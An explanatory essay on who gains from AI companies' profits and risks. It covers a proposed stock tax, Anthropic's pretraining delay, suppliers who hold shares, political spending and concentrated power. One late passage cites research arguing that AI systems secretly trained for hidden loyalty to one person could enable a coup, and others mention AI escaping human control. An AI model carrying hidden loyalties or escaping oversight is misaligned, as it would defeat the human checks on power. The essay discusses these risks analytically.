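Sanders's bill would give investors less reason to make new investments, because they would know that the government would take shares again. Taking half of today's shares once would not have this effect if investors believed it would never be repeated. Suppose an investor pays $100 million for a stake in a start-up and hopes that it will be worth $1 billion. If the start-up then passes $200 million in AI revenue, the fund's new shares would cut the stake's value to $500 million. The investor would get a fivefold return, even if they needed a tenfold return to cover failed investments. Each later sale of stock would transfer more to the fund.

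The threshold would also affect how companies behave. A company worth $5 billion with $199 million of AI revenue would owe nothing, but another $2 million of sales would cost its shareholders $2.5 billion. It might turn customers away or sell itself to a larger company. A rate that rose gradually with revenue would avoid most of this.

Investment can survive a very high tax if the government also shares the costs, as it does in Norway. Oil companies there can deduct their investment costs immediately for the special part of the 78% tax, and the state refunds the tax value of losses on that part. The government pays for much of each project and receives much of its profit. Sanders's fund would own half of a new data centre without contributing to its cost. Norway's oil fields also can't be moved abroad, while AI companies can. Sanders's bill would still tax an American AI company that moved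 its legal home abroad but was run from the United States. It couldn't stop founders from starting their next company elsewhere.

A 5% stake would do much less damage. If that investor's $1 billion stake shrank by 5%, it would still be worth $950 million. But investors might see the 5% as a first step toward a larger public stake.

### Constitutional limits

The Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders may challenge Sanders's bill in court. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Ordinary taxes don't count as a taking, and Sanders calls his measure an excise tax, but courts look at what a law does as well as its name. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay farmers for raisins it required them to hand over. Shareholders could argue that the bill similarly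 forces their company to hand over stock. If they won, the government might have to pay up to $7 trillion for the shares, which would defeat the bill's purpose.

Another rule requires a "direct" tax, other than an income tax, to be divided among the states by population. A tax on the value of a company's stock might count as a direct tax, because the company would owe it even if it had never earned anything. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on undistributed foreign profits but declined to decide whether Congress can tax gains that nobody has yet received. It's hard to predict how the Court would treat a tax on stock.

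A higher profits tax would avoid both problems. A voluntary gift would too, as long as the government didn't force it by threatening to block a company's models. The government could also buy shares, as other investors do, but 5% of a $1.5 trillion company would cost $75 billion. If the government borrowed that at 4.5%, it would pay about $3.4 billion a year in interest while the company paid no dividends. It would make money only if the shares rose enough to cover the interest. In August 2025 the government took 9.9% of the chip maker Intel by converting grants into stock at $20.47 a share, and by July 2026 the shares had risen by nearly 400%, Axios reports. Most chip stocks rose over that period, so the gain is weak evidence that the government picks companies well.

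### People outside the United States

Sanders's bill calls AI a product of "humanity's collective intelligence", but it would pay only people in the United States, and Altman's fund would pay only Americans. If Sanders's fund distributed $350 billion a year, each American would receive about $1,020. Dividing the same amount among everyone in the world would give each person about $43. "The Windfall Clause" considers a worldwide payment of this kind as one option, but American politicians have little reason to propose it.

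Other governments can tax what AI companies sell in their countries. Several already tax the revenue of large technology companies that have many local customers but book little profit there. Such a tax raises money even when the company loses money, and the company may pass some of the tax on to customers. In 2021 more than 130 countries backed a plan that would let the countries where the largest multinationals have customers share the right to tax a quarter of each company's profit above a 10% margin. If the plan applied to Anthropic at its third-quarter revenue and adjusted margin, those countries could together tax about $850 million of profit a year. At a 25% rate, they would collect about $210 million. The plan has never taken effect, and the United States opposes it.

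Countries can also buy shares. Norway's fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed companies on average. If it owned that much of a $1.5 trillion AI company, its stake would be worth about $4,000 for each Norwegian, while Altman's plan would give each American a stake worth $219. In 2026 Britain launched a fund of £500 million, or about £7 per resident, to invest in domestic AI start-ups. Poor countries have little money to invest, and buying AI shares would leave them less for clinics and schools. Their people stand to gain mostly from cheaper services, unless richer governments or AI companies choose to give them more.

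## What goes wrong when a few hold most of the return?

Taxes and gifts can move some of an AI company's profits to the public after it earns them. They have less effect on the owners' earlier decisions about how fast to build, whom to buy from and which politicians to support. People who expect most of the gain may take risks that others would refuse, and they can afford to influence the rules that would restrain them.

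### Who gains from a risk, and who bears it

Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion. It expects to gain $100 billion in value if it trains its next model now instead of first doing several months of safety work. Going ahead also carries a 5% chance of a disaster that destroys the company and does $10 trillion of damage to everyone else. On average, the owners gain $45 billion by going ahead, and everyone else loses $500 billion. The owners can profit from this risk because limited liability means they can lose only their shares, however large the damage.

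A person's view of this risk depends on how much of the company they own. Write *a* for a person's fraction of the company and *b* for their fraction of the outside damage. In billions of dollars, going ahead pays for that person as long as the chance of disaster is below

100a / (1,100a + 10,000b).

The table assumes that the damage falls evenly on 342 million Americans.

| Person | Highest chance of disaster worth accepting |
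|---|---|
| Founder with 10% of the company | 9.1% |
| Investor with ten times an equal share | 4.8% |
| Someone with an equal share | 0.9% |
| Someone with a thirtieth of an equal share | 0.03% |

The last row roughly describes a typical household in the poorer half of the country. The founder and that household could agree completely about the danger and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

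The example leaves out customers, who usually get most of the benefit of a new technology. If they gained $900 billion from having the model sooner, the country could accept a risk of up to 8.3%, nearly as much as the founder could. The owners' interests and the public's differ most when companies are racing, because customers gain little from one company's hurry if a rival is about to release a similar model. If $90 billion of the company's $100 billion came from business it took from rivals, and customers gained nothing, the country should accept a risk of only 0.09%.

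Founders also have reasons for caution that the formula ignores. An extra $10 billion changes little for someone who already has $20 billion, and an AI disaster might kill them too. If they gamble anyway, it is more likely because money and ambition affect their estimate of the risk than because of greed alone. A founder who sincerely puts the danger at 0.5% will go ahead, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that estimate is based on the evidence or influenced by the potential gains.

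In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and posts as So8res, asks whether being paid billions changes the morality of building a dangerous technology more safely than a competitor would. He has no confident answer, but he argues that anyone who takes on that task must also do everything they can to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary.

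### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has held itself back at some cost. It gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to a limited group of cyber defenders because the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced a delay in training the next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

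The post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei on why Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its makers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

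Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous AI by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the later training run can use better methods and make up most of the lost time.

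Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, required by law from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

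These are medians of very wide ranges, and Lifland wants much more than either. His group favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

The pretraining delay costs Anthropic too little to show whether it would put safety ahead of its owners. If the next model would raise revenue by a fifth, a six-week delay would cost about $1.6 billion in revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion at its public offering, so shareholders who cared only about money should accept that cost if the delay reduced the chance of a company-destroying disaster by about a tenth of a percentage point. The delay might cost more if a rival used the six weeks to overtake Anthropic.

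Investors didn't seem to mind the announcement. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, to $98.85. At that price, the seven founders' shares were worth about $12 billion more than the day before. Some buyers may have liked the prospect of a law that would also slow Anthropic's rivals.

Some readers suspected that the delay was a pretence. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that such a public statement would be risky to fake, because an employee would probably expose it.

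### Why one company won't stop alone

A third commenter, Roger Dearnaley, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a good outcome is 80% if Anthropic gets to very powerful AI quickly and 60% if another company does. If Anthropic stops and the others carry on, the chance falls by 20 points. A problem with this argument is that every company can believe it is the safest, though at most one of them is right.

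The same reasoning supports a rule that binds everyone. If a general slowdown raised the chance of a good outcome to 90%, even a company that refused to stop alone should welcome the rule. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support the tools needed for such a slowdown. It said each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Many of the signatories presumably own stock that a slowdown could make less valuable, which gives their request some weight, though they gave up little by signing.

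Competitors who agree to delay their products can break competition law, so companies may not be free to arrange this among themselves. Amodei (September 2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". He also admits that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

Karpf (2026) agrees with him about the incentives but draws a harsher conclusion. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the public offering. Amodei had compared the outside evaluators he invited into Anthropic to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter because a government can punish the bank.

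Amodei argues that a careful company can lead others to improve their safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the benefit doesn't justify the added speed if even the best company's precautions are inadequate. He had noted in October that Anthropic's prospectus treated pacing as a matter for the whole industry, and said the company would lose to its rivals if its AI did not learn to improve itself.

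On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week in *AISN #86*. One was Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel Prize in economics for work on contracts and ownership.

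The signatories agree about very little else. They include the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns to stop the development of the most powerful AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance faster. Others have founded or work for AI companies. The number of signatories shows how widely people distrust Anthropic's reputation for safety, but it isn't evidence of how large the risk is. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety.

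### Suppliers that are also owners and rivals

When Anthropic went public, seven companies bought $26 billion of its shares in a private sale: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft, Micron and TSMC Partners. The first five already supplied Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, according to Zinner. Several of Anthropic's big shareholders also own part of OpenAI or make their own models.

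| Company | Supplies AI developers with | Stake in Anthropic | Stake in OpenAI | Makes its own models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Cloud computing and chips | 13.4% | None known | Yes |
| Amazon | Cloud computing and chips | 14.6% | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing | Yes | About 23% | Yes |
| Nvidia | Chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Google's stake gives it slightly less reason to overcharge Anthropic. If it raises Anthropic's computing bill by $100, it gains $100 as a supplier and loses $13.40 as a shareholder. It still gains $86.60 overall, so competition from other cloud companies protects Anthropic much better than Google's shareholding does.

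The stake also gives Google less reason to compete for customers. Suppose a customer would bring $10 of profit to whichever company wins it. If Anthropic wins, Google still gets $1.34 through its shares and perhaps $3 of profit from the computing Anthropic rents to serve the customer. Winning is then worth $5.66 more to Google than losing, instead of $10, so Google would offer a smaller discount to win the customer. Most of the $4.34 reduction comes from the computing contract.

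Economists disagree about how much overlapping ownership matters. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu found in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018) that American air fares were 3% to 7% higher because the same funds owned shares in competing airlines. Later researchers used different methods on similar data and found no reliable effect. Airline investors could vote on who ran the airlines. The suppliers' Anthropic shares carry no general vote, so Google can't use its shares to make Anthropic compete less.

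A supplier's contract can give it power over a company that its shares don't. Zinner describes terms that set when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it misses rent. AMD, for example, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. That gives Anthropic a reason to install them on schedule even if it comes to prefer another chip. A supplier can use its contract as soon as Anthropic misses a payment or a milestone, while voting shareholders may have to wait months for a meeting. Zinner cautions that having such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

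SpaceX doesn't need shares to have this kind of power. It competes with Anthropic through Grok and also rents it computing capacity. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites one agreement in SpaceX's prospectus under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. The contract allows SpaceX to cancel, so Elon Musk could hurt a rival that way. But SpaceX would give up about $37 billion of revenue a year, at the rate Anthropic expected to be paying by December.

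Deals in which a supplier funds its own customer can also make demand look stronger than it is. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of an AI company's stock, and the AI company spends the money on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, but in effect it has acquired the stock for $3 billion. It can therefore afford to pay more for the shares than an ordinary investor would, and the high price may persuade other investors to pay it too.

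### What competition authorities have found

The US Federal Trade Commission studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), found that the cloud companies had received rights to shares or revenue and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to limit the developer's dealings with others. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services. The staff warned that these arrangements could make it costly to switch suppliers, leave other developers short of computing power and give the cloud companies sensitive information about a competitor. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

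British and European authorities mostly asked whether the investors had gained enough control for merger rules to apply.

| Authority | Partnership | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| UK Competition and Markets Authority, September 2024 | Amazon and Anthropic | Anthropic's British business was too small for a merger review |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority, November 2024 | Google and Anthropic | Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic |
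| UK Competition and Markets Authority, March 2025 | Microsoft and OpenAI | Microsoft had material influence but not control |
| European Commission, June 2024 | Microsoft and OpenAI | Microsoft had not acquired lasting control |

The British authority stressed that its Microsoft decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns. Merger law applies to changes of control, so a company can become very influential through a series of supply contracts without triggering a review. All these findings predate the November 2026 share sale, in which Microsoft, already a major shareholder in OpenAI, bought shares in OpenAI's largest rival.

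The suppliers' money has helped competition too. Without Amazon and Google, Anthropic might never have been able to afford the computing power to challenge OpenAI. It now buys from several competing suppliers, which limits what any one of them can demand. A ban on supplier investments would protect the independence of AI developers but might leave fewer of them. Authorities could get much of the same benefit by banning only exclusive terms and the sharing of confidential information.

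### Money in the 2026 elections

Spending on politics can be an excellent investment for a very valuable company. If a bill would cut Anthropic's value by 1%, its shareholders stand to lose about $14 billion. A $40 million campaign against the bill would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of passage by 0.3 percentage points. If the same bill were worth $60 to each American, the public would gain more than $20 billion, but hardly anyone would give money to a campaign to gain $60.

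AI companies and their owners spent on opposing sides in 2026. The table lists some of the largest sums they had raised, given or planned by the dates shown, so the final totals are probably higher.

| Source of the money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and others | $125 million raised in 2025 | Leading the Future, a group that backs candidates of both parties who prefer one national AI law to separate state laws |
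| Meta | $65 million planned, February 2026 | Candidates for state office who are friendly to the AI industry |
| Anthropic | $40 million given by July 2026 | Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants stronger AI safeguards |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million given in 2025 | MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump |
| Elon Musk | $10 million given, January 2026 | A group backing a Republican Senate candidate in Kentucky |

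Musk and the Brockmans may have had many reasons for their gifts besides AI. The sums in the table total less than 2% of the roughly $16 billion that campaigns and outside groups spent on the 2024 federal elections.

But money has more effect when donors concentrate it on a few races. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that sets safety rules for the largest AI developers. A group linked to Public First Action announced in February that it would spend $450,000 to support him.

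Anthropic (2026) says that Public First Action cannot use the company's two $20 million gifts to influence the election of any candidate. Even with this restriction, the gifts could free up other donations. If a nonprofit planned to spend $15 million of other people's donations on public education, a restricted gift of $20 million could pay for that work and leave the $15 million for other purposes.

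The cryptocurrency industry had already tried this kind of campaign. Its main political group, Fairshake, spent more than $130 million in the 2024 elections, including about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California who lost her primary. The industry reported that 53 of the 58 candidates it supported had won, but many were likely to win anyway, so the figure overstates the money's effect. The threat of a $10 million attack may matter more, because it can change how politicians vote without the industry spending anything.

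In general elections, advertising and canvassing seem to persuade few voters. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments and found an average effect of about zero. Contact had more effect in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels. The November result, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress, fits this pattern. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that voters sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI". But voters had many other concerns, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of AI money in either direction.

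Companies can also influence laws by helping to write them, since they know more about their technology than legislators do. In October 2026, a draft AI bill by Anthropic leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) found it stronger in some ways than a bill already before Congress and weaker in others. He thought it was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so many state laws. At the end of November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and let states go further, and that it should not weaken companies' liability for the harm they cause. The leak let critics object before the bill went any further.

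### Could a small group keep its power for good?

Large fortunes can grow faster than the economy. Suppose a group owns 1% of a country's wealth and earns 10% a year on it, while total wealth grows by 3% a year. If the group reinvests everything, it will own about 7% after 30 years. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that if AI and robots could do all human work, wages would no longer limit this process, and inequality would keep growing unless governments taxed capital heavily.

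Past fortunes have rarely lasted like this. Arnott, Bernstein and Wu's *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (2015) found that only 34 of the 400 people on the first *Forbes* list of the richest Americans, in 1982, were still on the list in 2014. Some had died and left their money to heirs, but many had spent it, given it away, invested badly or grown rich more slowly than the newcomers. AI could make fortunes last longer if it managed them better than heirs do, although it might also improve everyone else's investments.

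Who holds power may depend less on money than on whose cooperation a ruler needs. The economists Acemoglu and Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that European elites gave poorer people the vote because they feared revolution. Governments have also needed people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in armies. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could slowly remove these reasons to serve the public, even if nobody tries to seize power. For example, a government that got most of its income from a few AI companies might care more about pleasing them than about its voters, as some governments that depend on oil income do.

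*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a faster route. People who try to seize a country today need soldiers and officials to obey them, and some refuse. AI systems could do the same jobs without refusing, especially if someone had secretly trained them to be loyal to one person.

The same change could weaken a check inside AI companies. OpenAI's staff were able to reverse their chief executive's dismissal in 2023 because nobody else could build the models. According to Nolan, Anthropic has a little over 5,000 employees, while Walmart, a less valuable company, has about 2.1 million. If AI did most of the research, even 5,000 employees might have little power to stop a decision they thought was dangerous.

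O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, also worry about concentrated power, automated persuasion and weaker democracy. They note that misinformation can damage the institutions meant to oversee AI, which makes later problems harder to fix. But they blame an economy built around endless growth more than the people who own AI companies. On that view, giving every citizen shares would not be enough, because the new owners would want growth too. They would treat AI as a commons, but someone has to manage a commons, and a government in charge of very powerful AI could also entrench itself.

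People who doubt that entrenchment will happen can point to competition. Anthropic has already overtaken OpenAI in revenue, and a company whose rivals can catch up that quickly will struggle to entrench its power. This argument would fail if one company's AI began to improve itself much faster than the others'.

The state can also defeat very rich people. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld the breakup of Standard Oil into 34 companies. The breakup ended John D. Rockefeller's control of the oil market but made him richer, because shares in the new companies rose. Russia jailed its richest man, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, in 2003, and China stopped the public offering of Jack Ma's company Ant in 2020. These two cases show that a government can overpower a billionaire without making its citizens any freer.

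Slowness may be the state's biggest weakness. The government sued Standard Oil in 1906, and the final ruling came five years later. Its case against the telephone company AT&T began in 1974 and led to a breakup only in 1984. Anthropic became more than 20 times as valuable in the 20 months before its public offering. A company growing that fast could become far more powerful while a court case against it was still at an early stage.

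Democracies still have most of the means to prevent entrenchment. Legislatures can tax capital, courts can break up companies, and police and soldiers still take orders from elected governments. AI has not yet replaced the people whose cooperation those governments need. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend acting early, for instance by having outsiders check AI systems for hidden loyalties and by making sure no single person controls the AI used by an army.
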